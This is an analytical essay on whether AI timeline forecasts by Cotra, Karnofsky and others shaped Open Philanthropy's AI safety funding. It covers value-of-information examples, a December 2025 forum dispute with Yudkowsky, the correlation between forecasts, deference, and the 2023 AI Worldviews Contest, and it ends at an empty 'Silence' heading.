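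Ajeya Cotra's first estimate was meant to settle whether longtermist work could make reasonable use of all the money. This affected how much Open Philanthropy should set aside for that work, but it had little effect on the next year's grants because staff were already finding fewer suitable grantees than they wanted. In an EA Forum Q&A that February, Cotra wrote that she couldn't have found $10 billion worth of grants she was excited about and expected better ones in the medium term. When there are too few people to fund, lowering the bar adds few grants. An earlier forecast date is then mainly a reason to put more effort into finding and training people, if there is still time for that to work.

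### When another forecast is worth paying for

Even an interesting, well-made forecast helps with a grant decision only if at least one of its plausible results would change what the funder does.

Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks *p* is 15% and *k* is 4. A late-aimed dollar is worth 0.85 and an early-aimed one 0.6, so she plans to fund for late arrival. A research team offers to investigate the date first. She thinks there is a one in three chance that the team will convince her *p* is 35%, and a two in three chance that it will convince her *p* is 5%. (These average to 15%, as they should.)

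- **If the answer is 35%,** she switches to early-aimed work, worth 1.4 per dollar.
- **If the answer is 5%,** she keeps to her plan, now worth 0.95 per dollar.

Her average is 1.10 per dollar with the research and 0.85 without it. The study is worth funding if it costs less than about $2.3 million of the $10 million, because the remaining $7.7 million at 1.10 does about as much good as $10 million at 0.85.

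The same study is worth nothing to a funder whose *k* is 1.5, who should aim late even at 35%, or to one whose *k* is 20, who should aim early even at 5%. It is also worth nothing to the original funder if it can only move her estimate to 13% or 17%, since at *k* = 4 she changes her plan at 20%. In practice, studies are less decisive than the one in the example and take longer, so their results may arrive too late to improve the grants.

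Forecasting costs little compared with the grants it might improve. The $182,000 that Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts before 2022 would have paid for itself with a 1% chance of making one $55 million grant a third more valuable. This is a low bar, but a forecast only helps if the funder is willing to change the grant. Cotra wrote that the difference between 2050 and 2032 would affect Open Philanthropy's prioritisation, and that its staff were trying projects that could convince them of much shorter timelines than those in her report. Those projects were the right choice, because another careful argument for a date near 2050 would not have changed Open Philanthropy's plans.

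### Whether "could be soon" is enough

A technical safety researcher may reasonably feel that she needs to know only that advanced AI could come soon, because her choice of problem depends mostly on her skills, who can supervise her and where she sees a way to make progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own median was then around 2032, told Cotra he sometimes thought that even if he persuaded everybody to move their median from 2050 to 2032, it would make little difference to what they worked on. But he also felt that people who believed one date when the other was true would probably make large strategic mistakes.

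Karnofsky once gave a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that today's safety research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he came to see a real chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, when the methods might still be similar, and partly because conversations about open technical problems convinced him that there was plenty worth doing whatever the date. Someone who accepts both points has little reason to drop one technical problem for another when their estimate of that chance rises from 10% to 20%.

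"Could be soon" is still a forecast, and a funder has to estimate how likely "soon" is. A 10% chance of early arrival justifies aiming a dollar at that case if *k* is above 9, while a 1% chance requires a *k* above 99. "Could be soon" also doesn't help the funder choose between a five-year fellowship and a project that an experienced researcher can finish by next summer. Cotra agreed with Kokotajlo that the date might have a surprisingly small effect on many individual careers, but she thought many other people, especially those early in their careers, should change their plans substantially. Fellowships and training grants support these people, so the funder has to estimate the date even if the researchers it already supports can ignore it.

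## Whether the forecasts changed where the money went

The clearest case of a timeline forecast changing Open Philanthropy's priorities dates from May 2016, more than four years before Cotra published her report. Later cases are harder to find and interpret. In December 2025, several of the people involved publicly argued over whether a long median timeline had determined where the money went all along.

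### The 2016 decision

Karnofsky wrote that month that the high ranking he was about to give the cause depended on his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

Karnofsky based the 10% mainly on his discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, though surveys and trends were compatible with it. For several months the three had been listing "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that AI researchers hadn't yet reproduced. Three more early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. Karnofsky thought the list wasn't clearly very long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. One to three more breakthroughs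 as general as deep learning might be enough. Taken together, the six researchers' estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. In that case he could point to steps that were bound to be slow because they involved long experiments and regulators.

He also said that his estimate for AI, and therefore its rank, would have been lower if, for example, the six people compiling the list of problems had produced a longer and more varied one or given lower odds. So by his own account, the forecast was an input to the decision.

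Six is a small number, though, and Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He had tried to correct for it by requesting conversations with 35 other AI researchers, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and 25 of the conversations took place. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk hadn't spent much time on the subject. The conversations could reassure him that the field didn't find his view absurd, but they couldn't do much to test whether the right probability was 10% or 3%.

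Karnofsky was first drawn to the cause for reasons other than how soon transformative AI might arrive. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled publicly criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. He had taken the lack of support from relevant experts as a sign that they had good counterarguments and hadn't bothered to state them. Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and neither its critics nor a conference early in 2015 produced the counterarguments he had expected. By then he believed the risk was real, but he wondered whether all the new attention meant that the cause no longer needed Open Philanthropy. Over the course of 2015, his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive moved much earlier, which made an already promising cause look better. Open Philanthropy decided to help pay for the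 Future of Life Institute's grant round in the same period.

The 10% estimate helped determine how much senior staff time AI would get, but it had little effect on the kinds of grant Karnofsky planned. He expected to fund existing safety organisations, technical research on accidents, policy analysis, and fellowships to bring in more people. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that depended on precise predictions, and one of his main goals was to have more technically trained people thinking about the risks.

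### After the reports

Open Philanthropy had been committed to AI safety for years when its staff wrote their timeline reports. According to its *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, the worldview investigations team had come to work only on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. The team had set out to estimate the chance of early arrival, rather than the median date that readers mostly remembered from the reports.

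Open Philanthropy called these investigations a key input into its choice of causes. In the same post, it said it planned to keep giving at its current level while it built up the research, so it didn't expect the reports to change its total giving for 2020.

A year later, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended over $200 million of grants in 2020, mostly to GiveWell's top charities and six main focus areas, one of which was AI risk. The reports by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson were public by then. Open Philanthropy had also published David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth, which it thought "may help inform future funding priorities". It wrote that the team's next job included assessing the risks of transformative AI more thoroughly and writing up what they meant "for today's priorities". Much of the work of using timeline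 forecasts to set budgets therefore still had to be done in 2021.

The best evidence from the time that a forecast date could affect where money went is *AMA* (Cotra, 2021), a Q&A in which Cotra wrote that the difference between 2050 and 2032 would affect prioritisation. Asked what research she most wanted from others, she chose forecasting that would help settle how much to prioritise AI over other existential risks. She thought recent work on timelines and related questions had produced nothing definitive, but she found it useful in deciding where Open Philanthropy's money should go.

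Someone else asked Cotra which AI safety grants her colleagues would like to see more of, and her answer had nothing to do with dates. Speaking as a researcher and guessing at the grantmakers' views, she described funding a fairly senior person who could supervise several newcomers, such as a new professor with students, so that the field could grow exponentially. Growth of this kind is slow, since a professor who took on a first PhD student in 2021 might see that student finish in 2026, and the student's own students finish in the 2030s.

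Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (December 2020) describes AI policy grants that would be worth making whether transformative AI was 15 or 40 years away. The grants tended to go to research on how AI might develop and which capabilities could have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, to work on gaining high assurance that advanced systems are safe, and to building the field.

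Even a funder that took the new reports very seriously would have had little reason to change course in 2021. Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036 and Davidson gave AGI 8%, one above and one below Karnofsky's "at least 10%". In the two-scenario model, moving from 10% to 15% changes the decision only for a funder whose *k*, the advantage of an early-aimed dollar, is between about six and nine. We therefore can't tell from an unchanged portfolio in 2021 whether a funder followed its forecasts closely or ignored them.

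Cotra's update in August 2022 should have been a better test, because she raised her probability for 2036 to 35%. Open Philanthropy's spending did change around then. It made its first large grants to Epoch, and in late 2023 Cotra started work on her call for AI agent benchmarks. Both were obviously connected to timelines. But the first Epoch grant came two months before Cotra published her update, ChatGPT came out three months after it, and the FTX Future Fund collapsed that same autumn. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of one employee's revised forecast.

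Open Philanthropy gave a different reason for its next big shift, a decision to expand work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics. In an EA Forum post, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (albrgr, 2024), attributed the decision to the organisation's "chaotic macro environment" over the previous couple of years. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double spending on these risks over the next few years if staff could find good enough opportunities, while keeping a recently raised bar for grants.

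Cirstea commented that the plan to double spending was potentially "wildly conservative". Cirstea roughly estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling would bring it to no more than $300 million. Yet many of the people who had thought hardest about timelines now had median forecasts less than ten years away. If the budget had been based on these forecasts, a larger increase would have been natural. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* later put Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, which is above Cirstea's $300 million upper estimate, although the two figures may not count the same things.

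A document showing that Open Philanthropy approved, enlarged or refused a particular grant because of the date a report gave would be strong evidence that the forecasts affected funding. None of the main participants in the 2025 dispute cited one, though Yudkowsky had asked for proof of who held power over the money and some of those who answered had been close to the decisions.

Part of the gap may be deliberate. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as close advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. If that attitude was common, short timelines counted for more in private than the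 published record suggests, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

### The dispute of December 2025

Yudkowsky opened the thread by claiming that Open Philanthropy had held a median AI timeline of 30 years or more and thought catastrophe unlikely, and that these beliefs were "in control of funding". He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's timelines report and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI represented the funder's view, and that his institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises.

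He invited people to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT, either people with shorter timelines had real power over substantial sums or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their view. He would not accept as evidence tolerance of dissent in conversation, forum posts by mid-level employees, or a public statement that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared that statement to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week, just as a few passengers start to listen to the calls for the lifeboats.

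Yudkowsky was largely right about what people at Open Philanthropy believed. Shah, who had seen some of this more closely than the public could, agreed that if one had to ascribe a view to the organisation in about 2020, it would be a median roughly 30 years away. Yudkowsky had also remembered that leaders who disagreed with Cotra tended to expect AI later than she did, and this was true of Karnofsky, who was in charge of the AI work. Karnofsky pointed to a post from November 2021 as the best public account of what he had thought then and, broadly, for several years before. It gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and a two in three chance by 2100. He added that he now put the chance above 50% by about 2031, and conceded that his old view might count as bad timelines.

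Matthew Barnett pointed out in the parallel thread on the EA Forum that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if everyone who could profit from it used it. A person could expect such software in 2050 and still expect dangerous systems well before then.

The main disagreement was over whether the median forecast mattered. Shah thought it had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people almost always want to act on the scenarios in which AI comes early or the risk is high, which are easier to influence. Another commenter went further and estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios with earlier arrival and higher risk than Yudkowsky's figures of 30 years and 10%. The commenter said that many staff had thought early arrival was easier to influence,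 and that many had medians of under 30 years anyway. In the commenter's view, the safety work would have looked very different if staff had done whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years off and the risk was under 10%. The commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement as evidence but admitted to having backed up only some of these claims.

The same commenter thought it was slightly odd to ask which probability staff had acted on, since they can aim at a scenario they all consider unlikely if their money would achieve more there. So a median forecast of 30 years is consistent with a portfolio aimed at the next 15.

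Karnofsky, who had overseen the work, replied that between 2016 and 2022 he had put significant time and energy into asking what Open Philanthropy should be doing if it had ten, five or three years, and whether it was doing those things. A chance of between 10% and 50% by 2036 had felt like plenty of reason for urgency. He also objected to judging a funder's decisions by its predictions, comparing a funder to a trader, who has to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge but doesn't work nearly as hard on a full probability distribution for its price.

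He then argued that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and less effort on policy. He also recalled a fairly common view that grantmakers should give out as much money as they could. He didn't wish Open Philanthropy had done more of this, even if AGI was now a year away.

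This defence implies that some people with shorter timelines wanted the money spent faster and on different things, and that the leadership turned them down. Karnofsky's stated reasons don't depend on when AGI arrives, but a leader who had expected it by 2030 might have found them less convincing. Cotra's answer from 2021 also suggests that the median forecast made a difference. The best way to reconcile her with Shah is to read Shah as talking about the choice among technical grants, and Cotra about how much AI should get compared with other causes. The distant median could have held down AI's share of the budget while staff spent that share mostly on preparing for AGI to arrive early.

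Two Oxford philosophers objected to the parts of the charge that concerned them. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, remembered that many people had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff. He had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Toby Ord still had the results of an exercise he ran that year at the Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people, mostly well-known staff, drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. These figures are more useful than most of the recollections in the thread because they were recorded at the time. But they can't show whose dates prevailed at Open Philanthropy, because the institute received grants and didn't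 control Open Philanthropy's budget.

Yudkowsky was mostly unmoved. He answered that preparing for an early disaster excuses the expert on the ship only if things would have gone worse without him. In his view, ChatGPT finally made people take the danger seriously, and after that the influence of Open Philanthropy's opinions did a lot of harm. He said that when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably many years away and probably won't kill everyone, then pays them to write papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. The commenter who had defended the grants thought the ship comparison failed because Open Philanthropy had been one of the main actors preparing for AI to arrive early. The commenter also asked whether Yudkowsky's reply meant that evidence about where the money was aimed had been irrelevant.

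Yudkowsky first claimed that a distant median forecast determined where the funding went. He then claimed that money aimed at early arrival did harm because the people giving it didn't really expect early arrival. That may be true, but he named no papers as examples in the exchange, and a breakdown of the budget could not confirm or refute it.

His first-hand evidence, the conversation with Open Philanthropy staff, also covers less than his charge does. The conversation is unlikely to have taken place before about 2020, because staff held up Cotra's report as representative and she was circulating drafts of it around then. It therefore isn't evidence of why Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 or launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. Open Philanthropy also had reasons to be cautious about MIRI that were unrelated to timelines. In 2012, Karnofsky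 criticised MIRI's arguments, plans and lack of endorsements. A commenter in the thread recalled an Open Philanthropy write-up of a grant to MIRI, in which the funder considered a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy staff worried about their own credibility.

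Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss. Shah said that Open Philanthropy had published its staff's estimates to improve the discussion and never aimed to promote them. But Open Philanthropy put Cotra's report first under "AI timelines" in its list of key writings, so a busy reader looking for the funder's view would naturally have started there.

### What the grants look like

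If staff had planned around the 30-year median, choosing the grants that would be best if AI were at least 30 years away, their grants should differ from those of a funder who had the same median but planned for AI to arrive within 20 years.

| | Planning for 30 years or more | Planning for arrival within 20 years | What Open Philanthropy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Save most of the money and build up slowly | Spend as soon as good grants appear | Made large grants from 2017 and found fewer suitable grantees than it wanted |
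| AI companies | Little reason to back any one company | Good reason to be close to the leaders | Gave OpenAI $30 million |
| Policy | Wait until the technology is clearer | Build expertise now | Gave $55 million to start a policy research group |
| People | Students, including very young ones | Researchers who can contribute within a decade | Paid for five-year PhD fellowships |
| Its own research | When will AI probably arrive? | Could AI arrive within 20 years? | Asked about "the next couple of decades" |

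The right-hand column is closer to planning for 20 years, and the OpenAI grant is probably the best single piece of evidence. A funder who was sure that transformative AI would arrive after 2047 would have had little reason to pick a company less than two years old. The grant isn't conclusive, though. One commenter in the thread said it was compatible with long timelines, with short ones, or with Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, being very good at raising money.

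The fellowships are more ambiguous evidence than the table suggests. A student who started in 2020 would finish in 2025. That leaves 11 years of research if transformative AI arrives in 2036 and 25 if it arrives in 2050, so the grant makes sense in both cases. It makes hardly any sense if AI arrives within five years. Most of what Karnofsky planned in 2016 is similar, because he was looking for work that would be useful in many scenarios. A funder who succeeds at this will have much the same portfolio whichever part of the forecast they rely on. So the grants are good evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy behaved as if nothing important could happen before 2050, but only weak evidence that the early tail of the forecast changed any grant decisions after 2016.

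If the distant median harmed AI safety, it was probably by reducing how much effort funders made. Suitable grantees were already scarce in 2020, so a larger budget would have been hard to spend, and Shah didn't remember many fundable projects that would have spread the case for shorter timelines or higher risk. But a funder who saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 might have worked much harder to create such projects, by recruiting people to start organisations or hiring more grantmakers. Nobody in the thread described an attempt on that scale. Karnofsky's range of 10% to 50% is so wide that it could justify either level of effort.

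Almost all the testimony about Open Philanthropy's reasons dates from 2025, when planning for advanced AI to arrive early looked wise, and nearly everybody who gave it had a stake. Karnofsky was defending his own record, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he now works at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Shah had belonged to a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Yudkowsky's institute had depended on the decisions he was criticising. The 2016 posts, the description of the research team's question and Cotra's answers in 2021 are better evidence, because nobody wrote them to win this argument. They support the claim that Open Philanthropy cared about the 20-year window from the start.

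There is less evidence for Karnofsky's recollection of planning for ten, five and three years. In 2016 he described 20 years as the window a philanthropist should treat as urgent, and none of the large grants in the following years makes sense only on a horizon of three or five years. He may well have considered those horizons as often as he remembers and found little worth funding.

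## Whether long median forecasts reinforced themselves

By the end of 2021, Cotra's report, the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky's estimate all put the median date for advanced AI between 2050 and the early 2060s. They may have agreed because the evidence supported those dates, or because the people behind them read, funded and listened to one another. Yudkowsky's charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* conflates several versions of the second explanation, each of which would leave different evidence.

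| Loop | How it would keep dates late | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Forecasters reuse one another's numbers, and readers count the results as separate support | One figure turns up in several forecasts, and an error in it shifts them all |
| Deference | Grantees and readers adopt the funder's date, and their agreement then looks like confirmation | People can say whose date they hold but not why it is right |
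| Selection | The funder hires, pays or rewards people who agree with it | The people it picks hold dates close to its own, and the people it turns down don't |
| Silence | People with earlier dates keep them private | Private records from the time show earlier dates than public statements do |

Shared inputs and deference can keep a median forecast from changing, whether it is early or late. Explanations based on selection or silence need more evidence, because these favour late dates only if something made early ones unwelcome.

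### Shared inputs

In September 2021, Karnofsky used surveys of AI researchers, biological anchors and semi-informative priors to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In *AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021), he gave it at least a 10% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two in three chance by 2100. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that all the available estimation methods put it in this century, and tended to put it well before the end.

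Davidson's report doesn't support the apparent agreement about the median, since its central estimate was only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Karnofsky's estimate of two in three is much closer to Cotra's, which was almost 80%. He seems to have given Davidson's prior little weight beyond 2036, so the apparent agreement was based on Cotra's forecast, the survey and what Karnofsky already believed.

These sources had a lot in common:

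- Karnofsky had relied on Amodei in 2016, and Cotra developed her report in discussions with Amodei and Christiano. Karnofsky was also her manager and argued with her about the substance.
- Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from Carlsmith. Davidson used the same estimate, along with Cotra's figure for evolution.
- Cotra and Davidson both used the paper that found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition.
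- Davidson focused on 2036 because Karnofsky had.

The survey is the exception, even though Christiano co-founded AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy helped pay for it. The 352 people who answered in 2016 were conference authors, and most of them had probably never spoken to anyone at Open Philanthropy.

How much does the overlap matter? Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average is

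(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If *n* forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/*n*. The *n* correlated forecasts are therefore equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.7 for Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, the survey, Cotra's report and Davidson's report, the four are equivalent to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent forecasts.

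In years, suppose each forecast is typically off by 15. Someone who took the four to be independent would expect their average to be off by 7.5 years, but with a correlation of 0.7 the figure is about 13. Adding more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never be worth more than 1/0.7, or 1.4 independent ones. A forecast from a different source helps more. If the survey's correlation with each of the others is only 0.2, the four together are worth about 1.7. (Nobody has measured these correlations, so the numbers are only illustrations.)

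Correlation of this sort makes people too confident in a date, but it makes the date too late only if the shared input is wrong in a direction that delays the forecast. Cotra and Davidson both assumed much slower algorithmic progress than Epoch AI later measured. Davidson's 2023 model improved on Cotra's in other ways but kept that assumption. A reader in 2023 could easily have taken his median of 2043 as an independent check on Cotra's revised median of about 2040. If Epoch is right, both dates were too late for the same reason. There is no evidence this clear for any of the other loops.

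Karnofsky doesn't seem to have treated the agreement as strong confirmation. In the December 2025 thread, he quoted his November 2021 statement that he could sympathise with other people's probabilities of transformative AI from 25% to 75% by 2060, and from one in three to 80–90% by 2100. If he had thought he had four independent confirmations, he would have sympathised with a narrower range.

He was stricter about 2036. He could sympathise with a probability of 40–50% by then, but had a hard time seeing where anyone below 10% was coming from. His figure in 2016 was also 10%, and it hadn't changed after five years and several long reports. The forecast wasn't quite the same, though, because five of the 20 years had passed, which raised the implied yearly chance from about 0.5% to 0.7%.

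An outside team later checked Karnofsky's synthesis against the reports behind it. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found that his probabilities seemed reasonable in light of the reports, and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of those reports. This is useful evidence that Karnofsky summarised his sources fairly, but it has no bearing on whether the sources shared a mistake.

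### Deference

In October 2022, Sam Clarke suspected that far more people were reporting AI timelines than had worked out their own. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to (Clarke, 2022)* argues that people may be updating on each other's dates as if they were independent estimates, when all the knowledge comes from perhaps ten people. Clarke expected this to make people overconfident.

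That month, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines (Clarke, 2023)* reports that they most often named themselves. It also groups some of the other names into an "Open Philanthropy cluster", though a footnote says the label isn't meant to make any substantive claim. Cotra must have ranked high, because a commenter on the results pointed out that Epoch AI gave her less weight than the respondents had, and gave Samotsvety and Metaculus more.

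Survey respondents who said they defer to themselves are hard to interpret. Someone who has read Cotra's report, changed one number and adopted the result might sincerely consider that an independent view. One reader of the results suspected that Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years had influenced their beliefs more than they would have liked, even where they thought they had a view of their own. The survey was also small, open to anyone who saw it, and didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person they deferred to.

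Even so, it is decent evidence that deference was common and that people at Open Philanthropy received a good share of it, but much weaker evidence that deference kept forecasts long. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 two months before the survey, so anyone who followed her closely had moved too. Kokotajlo, the other person that reader mentioned, was arguing for earlier dates than her original report had given.

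Shah agreed in the December 2025 thread that some communities had deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy. He attributed this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to its money, and thought the rationalist community (the readers and writers around LessWrong) deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons. He thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

Shah also recalled that while he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley that Open Philanthropy funded, he asked someone from the funder for their view on a question. The person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to adopt anyone's beliefs without questioning them. He conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway.

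Yudkowsky, by contrast, recalls staff telling him which premises his institute should expect funding decisions to rest on. The two accounts are compatible, since they involve different organisations and possibly different staff, and an applicant asking why he isn't getting money needs a different sort of answer from a grantee asking for an opinion. Discretion in conversation could also achieve only so much when the reports were public. Open Philanthropy puts Cotra's 2020 report first in its list of writings on timelines and links to her 2022 revision only further down, though it tells readers to prefer recent work.

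Deference becomes a loop only if the borrowed dates return to the funder looking like new evidence. The survey behind Karnofsky's synthesis can't have returned them, because AI Impacts collected its answers in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, so the respondents can't have got 2061 from her. Conversations with grantees could have, but nobody has documented what was said in them.

### Selection

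Yudkowsky suspected that money had shaped the outside forecasts. He said a grantmaker can hire a group that advertises itself as superforecasters and get a 1% probability that AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He blamed both who gets chosen and people knowing who pays them, but had no estimate of how much each contributed.

The example is factually wrong because Open Philanthropy hadn't hired the forecasters. The Olympiad forecast apparently came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy did not fund, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The tournament ended in October 2022, and two grants for the Forecasting Research Institute's future work, totalling $6.3 million, came that December. The institute may well have hoped for that money while the tournament was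 running.

The superforecasters' answers were also not what people trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given. One commenter took Christiano's 8% for the Olympiad as a rough guide to Open Philanthropy's view, and gave Yudkowsky's figure as 16%. The superforecasters' figure was only 2.3%, by the institute's later count. They also expected far less spending on AI training than Cotra did. The commenter's simpler explanation was that most of the world, including superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

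Open Philanthropy did pay for Steinhardt's forecasts. He guessed that its money mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a rival forecasting company, and said that in retrospect the forecasters he got didn't seem especially good at AI questions. The funder therefore affected who made the forecasts. But Hypermind's forecasters expected faster progress than Steinhardt, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had expected, so they weren't repeating his view.

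Yudkowsky answered that the superforecasters, or their institutions, might have sensed that disagreement was welcome if it made Open Philanthropy look too worried. As evidence, he said that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that would change its mind, it predictably gave all the money to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk.

The contest's history counts slightly against this theory, because the idea came from the FTX Future Fund, which had announced a similar competition before collapsing. In November 2022, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and Open Philanthropy (2023) launched it the following March with $225,000 in prizes. Essays had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or, if AGI arrived by 2070, the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. The contest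 drew 135 entries, and six won.

| Prize | Winner | Argument | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years | Later, unless markets are wrong |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun our control of its goals | Lower risk |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1% likely to end up deceiving its trainers by default | Lower risk |
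| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the danger | Mixed |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitation probably poses no existential threat | Lower risk, for one method |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | The risk of catastrophe is about 1.6% | Lower risk |

Only one of the six is about dates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be high. Rates over 30 to 50 years are low, so either transformative AI is far off or markets are badly underestimating it. A reader with short timelines can conclude that the markets are wrong. A commenter on the EA Forum questioned the link to interest rates, since the promise of a longer life or the fear of missing out on enormous wealth might make people save more, which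 would lower rates.

Freitas-Groff's essay is the hardest to classify. He compared AGI with things like the arrival of humans among other species, dangerous inventions and defective products. Depending on how he combined these comparisons, the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His figure for AGI's control over the resources that people control now was between 5% and 60%. The exercise led him to think extinction less likely and AI more important than he had before.

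In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. His figure is low partly because of how he averaged. He argues that a plain average misleads when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Commenters replied that he should have reported the plain average of his data, which they put at 9.7%. One of them thought the bigger mistake was treating the forecasts for each stage on the way to catastrophe as independent.

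Yudkowsky's description is a little too strong but mostly right. Five of the winners lean the way he said, the sixth is mixed, and none argues for an earlier date or a higher risk. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the tournament, which leaned the same way. Schukraft called the write-up the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview.

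Schukraft said it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk, because the judges wanted the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. This explanation doesn't work for dates. The judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so a good case for AGI by 2030 would have challenged all of them. The contest had at least one essay on that side, Hobbhahn's argument that biological anchors should give shorter timelines, which a commenter listed among other highlights.

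We don't know how many of the 135 entries argued for earlier dates or higher risk. If half did and the judges had chosen at random, the chance that no winner did would be 1 in 64. If only a fifth did, it would be about 1 in 4. People who already expected AGI by 2030 may have preferred other work to writing essays for a funder, especially if they thought the funder couldn't be persuaded. Without knowing the split, we can't tell from the list of winners whether the judges were biased or few such entries were submitted.

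The panel's design still left it open to the charge. All the judges were Open Philanthropy employees, and their names were secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their work to one person's beliefs. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel, saying that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own people on the jury, and that homogeneous groups are prone to groupthink and polarisation. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink, but replied that the aim was to update the staff's thinking and that outsiders would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view. He was right about the aim, but an all-staff panel can't detect a blind spot that all its members share.

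He also mentioned another project in which Open Philanthropy would work directly with people who disagreed with it about AI risk. This was probably the study reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts from both sides. The study dealt with the danger from AI over the next century, so it did little to test the forecast dates.

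If the contest had helped long forecasts reinforce themselves, the winning essays should have strengthened the judges' belief in late dates. Schukraft said that the essays together hadn't changed the judges' views very much, even though two thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs. The effect on readers may have been larger. One commenter worried that people would defer to the winning posts because Open Philanthropy had picked them, despite its warning that the judges disagreed with some of the conclusions. Another was upset that the funder seemed to be treating the problem as less urgent at a time when the commenter thought it was most urgent.

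### Silence

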